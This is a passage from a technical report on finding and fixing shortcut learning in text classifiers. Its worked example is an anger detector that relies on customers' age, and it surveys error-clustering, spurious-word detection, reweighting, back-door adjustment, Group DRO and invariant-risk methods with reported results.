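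They tested only actor names, which occupy one or two places in a review, so a shortcut based on a speaker's style may work differently. Their method could also give misleading results for longer messages. For example, if a model gathers information from a whole sentence at the full stop, the method may give the full stop a high score even though the model has used the context.

The firm could still use its counterfactual pairs to look for heads that respond to age. Path patching needs both versions of a message to have the same number of words or word parts, which is rare after rewriting, so the firm would have to adapt the procedure. One option is to replace activations only at the last position, where GPT-2 gives its answer. After switching off any heads it finds, the firm should score the pairs again and repeat its test on balanced messages. If the model used those heads for the shortcut,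 the average gap of 2.09 in log-odds between the older and younger versions should shrink, while accuracy should stay close to 85%. If the gap stays the same, those heads didn't make the model respond to age, even if their activations closely followed the speaker's style.

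## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Most of the checks so far require the firm to suspect that age matters before it builds a balanced test set, rewrites messages in an older voice or trains a probe. If nobody has thought of age, the firm can look for something the model's mistakes have in common.

### Grouping the mistakes

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) explains why a shortcut's mistakes should resemble each other. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in these pictures, so the classifier will confidently call every white dog a cat. Mistakes caused by a gap in the training data tend to occur on similar inputs, in this case white dogs.

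Their search method treats the classifier as a black box. To look for false alarms, the firm would take new, unlabelled messages that the classifier confidently scores as angry and group them by similar features and scores. It would label one message from each group, then keep sampling, favouring groups that have produced many mistakes and groups it has barely examined. The method works only if the recorded features can describe the mistakes. If the firm recorded only product and region, calm older customers might be spread across every group, and the search would do no better than picking messages at random.

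*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) groups a classifier's mistakes without anyone having to choose the features. It takes the labelled test examples with the highest loss, roughly the top 2%, and clusters them by the classifier's final-layer activations. A language model, GPT-3, then suggests a name for each cluster, and the researchers measure accuracy on all test examples that fit the name. One sentiment classifier was right on 95% of Yelp reviews overall, but on only 85% of the reviews of movie theatres and 72% of 11 reviews of waterfront businesses. These gaps are probably exaggerated, because the researchers found the groups through mistakes in the same test set, so a firm should measure accuracy again on new messages.

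The names describe a group without explaining its errors. For clusters of more than 25 examples, they also became too general to be useful ("customer reviews of products"), so Rajani and colleagues split those clusters further. Some clusters contained wrong labels, such as reviews of "trashy movies" that annotators had marked as positive. If a firm finds a cluster of apparently calm older customers, it should have the messages relabelled, since the annotators may have missed polite anger.

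An alternative is to look for words that distinguish wrong predictions from right ones. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, developed an algorithm that finds a short, non-redundant list of such patterns. A newer method, *CB-SLICE* (2026), clusters mistakes by named concepts, but it needs the true value of each concept for every example, so age could appear in its results only if someone had recorded it.

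### What the constructed model's mistakes have in common

On 1,000 held-out messages, the constructed model that always follows age makes 100 mistakes: 50 false alarms and 50 misses. The table shows how many of the messages it gets wrong and right come from older speakers:

| Messages compared | Wrong predictions from older speakers | Right predictions from older speakers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 |
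| Calm only | 50 of 50 | 0 of 450 |
| Angry only | 0 of 50 | 450 of 450 |

If the firm compares all the mistakes with all the correct predictions, age seems irrelevant, because half of each group comes from older speakers. The pattern appears only when the firm separates false alarms from misses. It should then read the 50 false alarms next to correctly classified calm messages. The false alarms would include messages such as "yes, right, the parcel came, wonderful", while the correctly classified messages would contain more of "cool" and "wanna".

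Clustering could hide a shortcut based on the speaker's age. Rajani and colleagues set the number of clusters to about √(n/2) for n examples, which gives five clusters for 50 false alarms. These might be sensibly named "parcels", "boilers", "bills", "broadband" and "refunds", with none named "older customers". The firm should therefore also read all the false alarms together.

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) recommends looking for places where the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies. This check would find nothing in the held-out messages. About 390 of them get a score of 0.98, and about 2% of those are calm, as the score implies. On balanced messages, 15% of those with the same score would be calm. The model becomes overconfident only when the link between age and anger changes, so the firm should run this check on messages from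 new channels or periods.

The model's confidence is more useful when writing style suggests the right age group only 80% of the time. The model in that case raises 75 false alarms, of which 26% are in an older style, the same share as among all calm messages. But the 20 or so false alarms that score 0.94 are all in an older style, while the rest score 0.67 and are all in a younger one. About 14 of those 20 come from younger customers who write like older ones. If the firm looked up the customers' ages instead of reading the messages, it would probably dismiss the right explanation, which is that the model responds to style.

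### Separating genuine words from spurious ones

The firm can also examine the words the model associates most strongly with anger. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a second classifier to judge whether such words are genuine evidence. They studied sentiment and toxicity, and the misleading cues were single words such as "Spielberg", which predicts positive film reviews without expressing praise.

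They began with a logistic regression on short texts and selected the words with the largest weights. For each occurrence of a word, they took up to five words on either side and used BERT to find the most similar context in a text without that word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative review. "Under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both reviews were positive. With positive labels coded as 1 and negative ones as −1,

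effect of a word = average of (label of the text with the word − label of its closest match).

"Refreshing" should have a large effect and "spielberg" a small one. The effect is unreliable for words with no close match, so Wang and Culotta also gave the second classifier measures of how close the matches were. This classifier learned from words that two people had marked as genuine or spurious, with 96% agreement. Wang and Culotta say that 200 to 300 marked words are enough, and two of their four datasets had fewer than 120.

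The next table gives the AUC for separating spurious words from genuine ones (0.5 is chance). In the last column, the classifier learned from the other dataset on the same task:

| Dataset | Words from the same dataset | Words from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 0.686 | 0.744 |

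These scores are good enough to shortlist words for a person to check, but not to delete words automatically. A firm could save some work by reusing marked words from another project.

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the sentiment classifiers, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On reviews where these words were misleading, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg, the AUC rose by up to 20 points for films and 30 for Kindle books. On reviews where the words had helped, it fell by about 20 points. These reviews were more common, so the overall score fell.

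The method could fail to identify shortcuts based on age because it compares only ten neighbouring words, which may not be enough to indicate the speaker's age. For example, the constructed expression from the data checks appears in 20% of older speakers' messages and 2% of younger speakers', whether or not they are angry. If every match came from a speaker in the same age group, the expression's effect would be zero and the firm would correctly suspect a shortcut. If the matches came from speakers of any age, its effect would be about 0.7 on a scale that ends at 2, and it would look like evidence of anger.

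Training can also change which words the model treats as similar. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that spurious correlations pull unrelated words together in a model's internal representation, and they built a measure to detect those words. If "shed" moved close to "furious" during training, the firm would have reason to investigate "shed".

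### Proposing and testing rules automatically

Lists of single words leave out patterns such as a message without capital letters. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for a wider range of patterns and tested whether the model used them. They began with natural language inference, where researchers already knew some shortcuts, such as the link between negation and contradiction. They trained BERT and the related model RoBERTa on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and used 5,000 of the pairs for the search.

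First, GPT-4o read the pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that seemed unnecessary for the task. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns yes or no for any pair, for example whether the hypothesis contains "no", "never" or another negation. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty rules. Because the rules are code, they give the same answer every time and take little compute to run on a whole dataset.

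Next, Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests and requiring an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Each pattern had to pass the test again on pairs they had held back. They merged patterns that tended to occur together and kept the ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

The third step uses examples that conflict with the pattern to check whether the model relies on it. If negation is associated with contradiction, for example, these are pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. The pattern passes if the model wrongly predicts contradiction more often for these pairs than for non-contradictions without a negation.

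A pattern can pass that screen because of something else that accompanies it, so in the last step GPT-4o removed the pattern from a pair while trying to preserve the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without being given the expected answer. The researchers counted a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

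The table shows how many patterns survived each step for inference, and for a second task, detecting toxic comments:

| Step | Inference | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes patterns | 625 | 1,695 |
| Remove duplicate descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 | 418 |
| Merge rules that select the same examples | 172 | 223 |
| Test and replicate the association, keep the best | 10 | 10 |
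| Screen on conflicting examples | 10 | 10 |
| Confirm by editing: BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Confirm by editing: RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

The confirmed inference patterns included the known ones, negation and high word overlap between the two sentences. Removing them lowered the label's probability by about 7 to 15 points on average. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa, so a firm that replaces its model has to repeat the last two steps. The whole search cost less than $10 in language model fees.

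The editing test did not confirm that either model uses the pattern with the highest odds ratio, a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this case is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as for some confirmed patterns, but the test included only 27 pairs. The researchers calculate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size.

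They also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. On HANS, a test set designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut, the best of several methods raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%.

### Why zero shortcuts on sentiment proves little

Sentiment is the closest of these tasks to anger detection, and the editing test confirmed no shortcuts there. Ravuru and Srivastava searched two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and kept ten patterns from each. Only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns appeared in enough reviews to test. Removing them changed BERT's predictions by an average of 0.3 percentage points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

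The researchers had expected this, because all the patterns were lists of sentiment words, such as "terrible" and "superb". These words correlate with the label because they express what the task measures. The experiment therefore never tested a plausible shortcut, such as a director's name or a reviewer's style, and it covered only one model, trained once. The result also does not show that BERT ignores "terrible", because each edited review still had to express the same sentiment in other words, and a competent classifier should recognise that sentiment.

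For toxicity, the editing test had the opposite problem. The data were online comments, labeled separately for whether they mention groups such as Muslims or black people, so the confound was the group a comment mentions, not the group its writer belongs to. Without using the group labels, the search found patterns that covered six of the eight groups, all but "male" and "female". It also confirmed a list of insults, including "idiot" and "stupid", as a shortcut, with the largest effect of all ten patterns. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, and Wang and Culotta's word classifier ranked the same two words among the most genuine signs of toxicity.

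Either the edits made the comments less toxic, or the model is right to pay attention to insults. A reviewer judged that 49 of 50 edited comments still deserved their original label, but only five of the 50 edits were chosen to test the insults pattern. For an anger classifier, the same procedure might confirm "furious" as a shortcut. The editing test measures whether the model depends on a pattern, so a person still has to decide whether that dependence is a mistake.

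The toxicity patterns were still useful for retraining. When Ravuru and Srivastava used them to define groups and retrained only the last layer on those groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using human labels for the groups. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

A simpler search that counted single words found only insults, and its patterns gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% after the same retraining. But with a different retraining method, the simpler search did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. The researchers needed the group labels to measure these results, so a firm with no record of age could retrain this way but couldn't tell whether accuracy for the worst group had improved.

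### When the search finds only fragments of age

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their method doesn't detect style or topic, because neither can be expressed as a yes-or-no rule. A rule can still capture parts of an older writer's style, such as a formal sign-off, a full stop after every sentence, the word "wonderful" or a mention of a garden shed. It is unclear whether the search would keep such features and whether anyone who saw them would think of age.

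An expression could pass the early steps even if the model ignored it. The constructed expression that older speakers use in 20% of their messages would have an odds ratio of 5.6 for anger, similar to the sentiment words in the IMDB list. It would also pass the screen on conflicting examples. Of the 19 calm messages that contain it, 10 come from older speakers, so the model that always follows age would flag 53% of them as angry, compared with 8% of the calm messages without it. These figures would be the same whichever words the model used to recognise older speakers.

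The editing step would then reject many of the fragments. Suppose the gap of 2.09 in log-odds between an older and a younger style comes from 20 small cues of equal weight. Changing one cue from older to younger shifts the log-odds by 0.10. A calm message that scored 0.33 would now score 0.31, and no message's score could change by more than 2.6 percentage points, which is below the threshold of 3. Testing one pattern at a time, the firm would discard all 20, although changing them all together would lower the score from 0.33 to 0.06.

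Removing several patterns together helps, as Ravuru and Srivastava usually did. Changing four of the cues at once would lower the score to 0.25, enough to pass. The firm would then have a list of four confirmed shortcuts, perhaps a sign-off, a punctuation habit and two words, with no indication that they share a source. If it removed only those four, the other 16 would still reveal the speaker's style.

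Merging related patterns would not reveal the source either. Ravuru and Srivastava merged patterns only when their correlation was above 0.7, and two expressions like the constructed one would have a correlation of only 0.08 if they were otherwise unrelated.

The firm can look for a common source by counting how many of the patterns each message contains, including those that failed the editing test. With ten expressions like the one above, 89% of older speakers' messages would contain at least one, compared with 18% of younger speakers'. The firm should compare this count with everything it knows about its customers, such as age, region, product, channel and length of contract. The count might correlate more strongly with channel than with age, for example if formal sign-offs come mainly from scanned letters. Once the firm has identified a likely source, it can return to balanced test sets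 and counterfactual pairs to test it.

If nobody recorded age, the firm can read and compare messages with high and low counts and ask what kind of person wrote each set. Readers might decide that the writers differ in age, but they might instead settle on formality or education, so their answer is only a hypothesis to test.

### Odd-looking words that are good evidence

A search for shortcuts can also lead the firm to remove a useful cue. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" sounds positive but predicts a negative review. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, explain that customers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. "Problems" predicts positive reviews because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". Both associations held in new reviews of the same kind.

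An anger classifier will have similar cues, such as the word "third", because customers who write "this is the third time" usually have a reason to be annoyed. A developer who deleted this cue because it looked unrelated to anger would make the classifier worse.

Qu and colleagues tested whether people can recognise good evidence of this kind. They showed 300 people four odd-looking words each, and asked which sentiment each word predicted and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. All the words were useful to the classifier, a logistic regression. Without help, participants chose the right sentiment half of the time, no better than guessing. They answered both questions correctly only a quarter of the time.

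Other participants saw sample reviews, typical phrases containing the word, or a chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews. Compared with having no help, the chart alone led to more correct answers, but participants were no better at explaining those answers and found the chart no more trustworthy. The best results came from combining the chart with either reviews or phrases.

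The study has a serious limitation for a firm looking for shortcuts. It doesn't show that these tools help people reject bad evidence, because the right answer to the second question was always yes. A chart would make a proxy for age look just as convincing as "fit", since 83% of the messages with the constructed expression are angry. Qu and colleagues warn that people may accept a feature because of the numbers alone, without understanding it.

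Reading examples gives the firm a better chance of telling the two apart. In messages with "third", it would find repeated failures that explain the anger, while those with "shed" would mention deliveries to sheds, some of them satisfactory, and nothing about the shed that explains the anger. If the firm knows its customers' ages, it can also check whether the word still predicts anger within each age group.

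Even a valid cue may not work for every product. The word "minutes" predicts positive reviews of car products, which people can install in minutes, and negative reviews of pet products, which break within minutes. A firm that trains its anger classifier on data about one product should recheck such words before using it for another.

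## Retraining the model and testing it again

If the tests show that the classifier relies on age, the firm has to retrain it. The firm's options depend on whether it can collect new messages and how many of its customers' ages it knows. In the constructed example, a complete correction would reduce the weight of age to zero and leave the anger cue's weight at 1.73, but accuracy on held-out messages would fall from 90% to 85%.

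### Collecting the missing messages

The most direct remedy is to collect more calm messages from older customers and more angry ones from younger customers, since the training data contain only 50 of each. The table shows what happens as both numbers rise, if a model can always infer age from the text:

| Messages in each rare group | Weight of age | Score of a calm-sounding older message | Score of a calm-sounding younger message |
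|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.20 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 450 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Sixty new messages, 30 of each kind, would be just enough for the anger cue to outweigh age and decide every yes-or-no answer. The scores would still depend heavily on age, and the difference between ages would disappear only after the firm had added 400 messages to each rare group. The firm should search for these messages in all its channels and products, so that they don't differ from the old ones in some other way.

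### Rebalancing when the firm knows every speaker's age

If the firm has no new messages, it can subsample its training data so that the groups are equal in size, as it did for the balanced test set. This leaves 200 of the original 1,000 messages.

Reweighting keeps every message but makes errors on the rare groups count for more. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, treat the training data as an incomplete sample from a balanced dataset, in which some groups had a smaller chance of being observed. Dividing by that chance corrects the average loss. With two age groups, the weight of a message is

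1 / (2 × share of messages with the same label that come from the same age group).

Older speakers wrote 10% of the calm messages, so each of those gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5. Each angry message from an older speaker gets 1/(2 × 0.9) = 0.56. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 messages. But the model still has only 100 conflicting examples to learn from, so the weighted data provide less information than 1,000 balanced messages. The usual estimate of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, here 1,000²/2,778 = 360.

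A smaller effective sample leaves more room for chance. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for the weight of style in a logistic regression that uses only style and the anger cue. The true weight is zero in all three cases:

| Method | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 200 | ±0.39 |
| Reweighting | 360 | ±0.29 |
| Collecting 800 more messages | 1,800 | ±0.13 |

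If the model ended up with a weight of 0.39 on style by chance, a calm message would score 0.21 in an older style and 0.11 in a younger one. A neural network has far more weights to estimate, so the firm should expect larger errors from it.

Landeiro and Culotta compared subsampling, which discards data, with other corrections on the word-count classifiers described earlier. When they predicted a Twitter user's city and strongly changed the link between city and gender, subsampling was one of the two best methods. On film reviews it did about ten points worse than the others, because the groups were so unequal that few reviews remained. Subsampling worked best after a sudden change. When the Canadian government changed and the researchers had only five members of the new parliament to train on, it beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Once they had 58, back-door adjustment overtook it.

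*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) describes resampling as a simple and effective baseline, but cites work in which making the groups exactly equal did not work best. The firm could therefore try a few group proportions and compare the results on validation messages.

Reweighting can lose its benefit when the model is very large. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that increasing a model's size beyond what it needs to fit its training data perfectly can make it rely more on misleading correlations. If the model has memorised a calm message from an older customer, its loss on that message is close to zero, so multiplying the loss by five changes little. The firm can reduce memorisation by stopping training early or penalising large weights.

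### Back-door adjustment

Instead of rebalancing the data, the firm can give the model each speaker's recorded age during training and then average over the possible ages when it scores a new message. Landeiro and Culotta adapted this method, called back-door adjustment, from causal inference:

p(y | x) = sum over z of p(y | x, z) × p(z).

Here x is the text, y is the label and z is the age group. The firm needs the ages only for training. Half of the speakers in the constructed data are over 60, so each age group gets a weight of 0.5. An angry-sounding message has a 0.98 probability of anger if an older person wrote it and 0.39 if a younger person did, so its adjusted score is the average, 0.68. For a calm-sounding message, the probabilities are 0.61 and 0.02, so the adjusted score is 0.32. These scores don't depend on the speaker's age, and the model is right 85% of the time in every group.

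The adjusted scores are closer together than the 0.85 and 0.15 that the anger cue alone would give. A threshold of 0.7 would now flag no messages and a threshold of 0.3 would flag every message, so the firm has to choose its threshold again.

The method also has to stop the model from inferring age from the text. Suppose that style indicates the right age group 80% of the time. A model trained without the recorded ages gives style a weight of 1.05. When the recorded ages are included, style adds no information about anger, because in this constructed example style and anger are linked only through age. The model therefore gives recorded age the full weight of 2.20 and style a weight of zero. Averaging then removes the effect of recorded age.

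The penalty that keeps a model's weights small can leave part of gender's effect in the weights of the style words. Landeiro and Culotta therefore recorded gender as 10 instead of 1. The same effect then needs a weight only a tenth as large, which the penalty barely reduces. In the Twitter experiment, this brought the weights of words such as "makeup" close to zero, while words such as "brooklyn" remained important.

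The results given earlier, a gain of about 20 points under strong shifts and a loss of at most about 2 without any, came from this version. With the ordinary value of 1, the adjusted classifier was about 15 points less accurate under strong shifts, so most of the gain came from the change of scale. To choose the value, Landeiro and Culotta drew subsets of the training data with links from 10% to 90%, tested each candidate across them, and picked the one with the highest

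mean(F1) − standard deviation(F1) / λ.

A smaller λ favours a model whose performance stays steady when the link changes. The procedure needs only the training data and the speakers' ages, so the firm could also use it to choose settings for any of the other remedies.

Errors in the recorded ages weaken the correction. When Landeiro and Culotta deliberately mislabeled some users' gender, the adjusted classifier lost much of its advantage as the errors increased. In the constructed example, if 10% of the recorded ages were wrong, the weight on style would fall only from 1.05 to 0.67. A correction based on account holders' dates of birth could therefore leave much of the shortcut in place.

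### When a correction does harm

Correcting for a variable that barely affects the text can make a classifier worse. Landeiro and Culotta found this when they predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews while adjusting for both business type and the reviewer's gender. Compared with ordinary training, adjustment improved F1 by up to 20% when the link between sentiment and business type changed, but did slightly worse when the link between sentiment and gender changed.

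Those reviews reveal little about gender, so there was almost no shortcut to remove. The recorded gender still helped to predict the label in the training data, and the researchers think the model overfitted to it. They suggest adjusting more strongly for variables that affect the text more. A firm whose messages reveal hardly anything about age could therefore keep its model as it is.

Like erasing an age direction, a correction can make the model rely less on genuine signs of anger that are linked with age, such as swearing. The firm can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on messages with and without swear words, before and after the correction.

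### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) writes the objective as

minimise over models f: the maximum over λ of λ₁L₁(f) + … + λ_G L_G(f),

where L is the loss in each group and the weights λ are at least zero and add up to 1. For any given model, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

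In the constructed example, the model that combines both cues has a log loss of 1.40 on each group of conflicting examples and 0.09 on the other two groups. Its average loss is 0.22 because the conflicting examples are rare. A model that uses only the anger cue has a loss of 0.42 in every group. Ordinary training favors the first model, and Group DRO favors the second.

Training usually alternates between raising the weights of the groups with high losses and updating the model to reduce the weighted loss. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) describes both steps. A common variant adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, so smaller groups get a larger addition. With C = 5, as in that paper, this would add 0.71 for a group of 50 messages and 0.24 for a group of 450.

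Group DRO can fail in the same way as reweighting. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it can produce a classifier as biased as one from ordinary training if the model overfits the rare groups, so it needs strong regularisation and early stopping. It also requires group labels for all training and validation examples. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that the method treats each group as fixed, though the examples within it may change. For example, a model could do well on today's calm older customers and badly on those who turn 60 in ten years.

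### Training against an age predictor

Adversarial training, which Elazar and Goldberg used to try to hide an author's age, can also serve as a remedy for shortcut learning. *Controlling for Confounders in Multimodal Emotion Classification via Adversarial Learning* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and Mower Provost, 2019) applied it to emotion recognition in speech, with stress as the confound. The study used 2,648 utterances from 28 people, recorded during the University of Michigan's final exams and again afterwards. The networks received the sound, the words or both, and rated either activation (how agitated the speaker is) or valence (how positive the emotion is) as low, medium or high.

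The adversary was a stress classifier. A *gradient reversal layer* multiplied its corrections by −λ before they reached the main network, which in effect minimised

emotion loss − λ × stress loss.

The table shows unweighted average recall for networks that used both sound and words, where chance is 33.3%. IEMOCAP is the corpus of acted scenes mentioned earlier, which played no part in the training:

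| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, same dataset | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| Valence, same dataset | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Stress, read from the activation network | 42.5% | 32.2% |
| Activation, IEMOCAP | 42.2% | 45.9% |
| Valence, IEMOCAP | 43.1% | 47.2% |

Removing stress lowered performance on the original dataset and raised it on the new one, as expected if the ordinary network had used stress as a shortcut. With words alone, which is closer to the firm's task, recall on IEMOCAP rose from 40.1% to 43.6% for activation, but the increase for valence was not statistically significant. The gains are modest, and all the results on the new dataset remain much nearer to chance than those on the original. Jaiswal and colleagues didn't control how stress was linked to emotion in the new dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work if the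 link were reversed.

An adversary's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, so the firm would have to train a new probe on the finished model, as Elazar and Goldberg did.

An adversary trained on the firm's usual messages would, like a probe, use the anger cue to predict age. This would penalize the model for detecting anger, so the firm should train the adversary on balanced or reweighted messages.

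### When the firm knows only some ages

*Last-layer retraining* needs far fewer age labels. The firm trains its classifier in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small balanced dataset. The method relies on earlier findings, which Zhou and Zhu cite, that a network trained in the ordinary way represents both useful and misleading features well, and that its errors come mainly from how it weights them.

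When style can be detected 80% of the time, the constructed model's last layer computes 1.73a + 1.05g, where a is the anger cue and g is style. Retraining this layer on balanced messages would leave the weight on anger unchanged and bring the weight on style close to zero. With 50 messages from each group, the margin of error would again be ±0.39. A real last layer is much harder to estimate. BERT's has 768 inputs, so the firm would need to restrict the weights or collect more messages. It should use messages that weren't in the network's training data, because the network may have memorised those.

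The firm could also use the known ages to train an age predictor, apply it to the remaining messages, and run Group DRO on the predicted groups. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* describes such two-stage methods and notes that identifying the groups requires careful tuning. Errors in the predicted ages would weaken the correction, as they do in back-door adjustment.

A few known ages are also enough to make counterfactual pairs, because a language model needs only some examples of each voice to rewrite a message in the other. The firm could rewrite all 1,000 training messages this way, keep their labels, and train on both versions. Each combination of voice and label would then contain 500 messages, so voice would no longer predict anger.

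The rewrites have to change the voice without changing how angry the message is. If a third of them failed to change the voice, the weight of age would fall from 2.20 to 0.55 instead of to zero. If the language model softened angry messages whenever it imitated an older customer, the classifier would learn to treat courtesy as a sign of anger.

Román Jaimes used pairs of the opposite kind, which keep the misleading feature and change the correct label. In natural language inference, he left a suspicious hypothesis such as "Nobody is in a pool" unchanged and had GPT-5 mini edit the premise until the relationship between the two sentences changed. He kept an edit only if two language models both approved it. He then trained his small classifier further on 14,631 original examples and their edited versions, and measured how often it got both members of a pair right:

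| Training | Both members right | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 63.5% | 89.4% |
| Further training on pairs only | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| Further training on pairs and original data | 81.0% | 88.4% |

Mixing in an equal amount of original data, newly sampled for each pass, prevented most of the loss in ordinary accuracy. The same language models produced the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier adapting to how those models edit.

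For the firm, a pair like this would be an angry message from an older customer and a calm version of it in the same voice. Mixing in the original messages would bring back part of the link between age and anger. With 1,000 balanced messages and the 1,000 originals, 700 of the 1,000 older messages would be angry, and age would still have a weight of 0.85. Most of Román Jaimes's original examples probably didn't contain the 20 suspicious word pairs he targeted, but every customer message has a style. The firm should rebalance the original messages before adding them.

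### When the firm knows nobody's age

Some methods try to find the conflicting examples from the model's own mistakes. The best known, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains one model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the messages the first got wrong. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) is similar but retrains only the last layer. Zhou and Zhu show that both are forms of the reweighting formula above, with the mistakes used in place of the unknown groups.

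The paper's own method, CCR, also begins with ordinary training but adds a penalty for overlap between features in the last layer. It then weights messages by whether the model got them right, and retrains the last layer to favour features whose removal would change a correct answer.

The next table gives average and worst-group accuracy for BERT on two tasks. For toxic comments, the confound was whether the comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. For inference, it was negation. Apart from the results for CCR, the figures come from a 2023 paper by Qiu and colleagues:

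| Method | Groups known in training | Toxicity: average | Toxicity: worst group | Inference: average | Inference: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Group DRO | All | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Some | 87.2% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| JTT | None | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| AFR | None | 89.8% | 68.7% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
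| CCR | None | 90.0% | 70.7% | 80.7% | 75.2% |

These results are old, and BERT dates from 2018, but in 2026 the groups that UNMASK discovered automatically led to similar worst-group accuracy on toxicity. Knowing the groups made little difference for toxicity but more for inference.

Writing style is a closer parallel to age. Zhou and Zhu tested style as a shortcut on Yelp reviews rewritten to imitate Hemingway or Shakespeare, with 76% of the two-star training reviews in Hemingway's style. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with ordinary training, 85.8% with JTT and 88.7% with CCR. They ran each experiment once, so chance could explain some of these small differences.

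The constructed example shows when this approach can go wrong. If the model always follows age, its 100 mistakes are the 100 conflicting examples, and giving them extra weight corrects the shortcut. If style suggests age only 80% of the time, the anger cue determines every answer, and the 150 mistakes are the messages where that cue is misleading. Counting these messages three times in retraining would reduce the model's weight on the anger cue from 1.73 to 0.64 and leave its weight on style at 1.05. The retrained model would then follow style whenever the two cues conflict, which the first model did not do. Before using such a method, the firm should read the mistakes and check that they are the messages it wants the model to learn from.

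Even methods that don't need known groups for training may require them later. *ProME* (2026) infers groups for its training data but uses known groups to choose between models and to test them, so the firm would still have to find out some of its customers' ages.

### Using regions or periods instead of ages

A firm without ages may know which region, channel or month each message came from. *Invariant risk minimisation* uses such divisions, called environments, to find features whose relationship with the label stays the same. Its usual form minimises the sum, over all environments, of

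loss + λ × (slope of the loss at w = 1)².

Here w is a number that multiplies all the model's scores. If the slope is zero, making the scores slightly more or less extreme wouldn't reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose the constructed data come from two equally large regions. Age predicts anger correctly 95% of the time in the first and 85% in the second, while the anger cue is correct 85% of the time in both. The model that combines both cues is underconfident in the first region, with a slope of −0.045, and overconfident in the second, with a slope of 0.046. A model that uses only the anger cue has a slope of zero in both. With λ = 100, the penalty on the combined model is 0.41, slightly more than the 0.40 by which using age reduces its loss. A model that gives age a small weight would do better than either, so the penalty may weaken the shortcut without removing it.

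Grunenwald and colleagues used this method in the nine comparisons described earlier, training on two environments where the misleading link differed in strength. It was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training when they reversed the link, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data. The largest gain was on film plots with a planted word that depended on the genre, where accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%.

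The three settings with a common cause resemble age most closely, and the evidence from them is less consistent. The main results show gains of 6.9, 13.7 and 45.5 points. But when the researchers searched for a good value of λ, ordinary training did better in all 12 comparisons with a common cause, according to their figures, although they write that the invariant method always won. The common cause also affected the label equally in all their environments, and only the planted word's reliability varied. They say that the method fails if the cause's effect on the label varies, so it might fail for a firm whose older customers really are angrier in some regions than in others.

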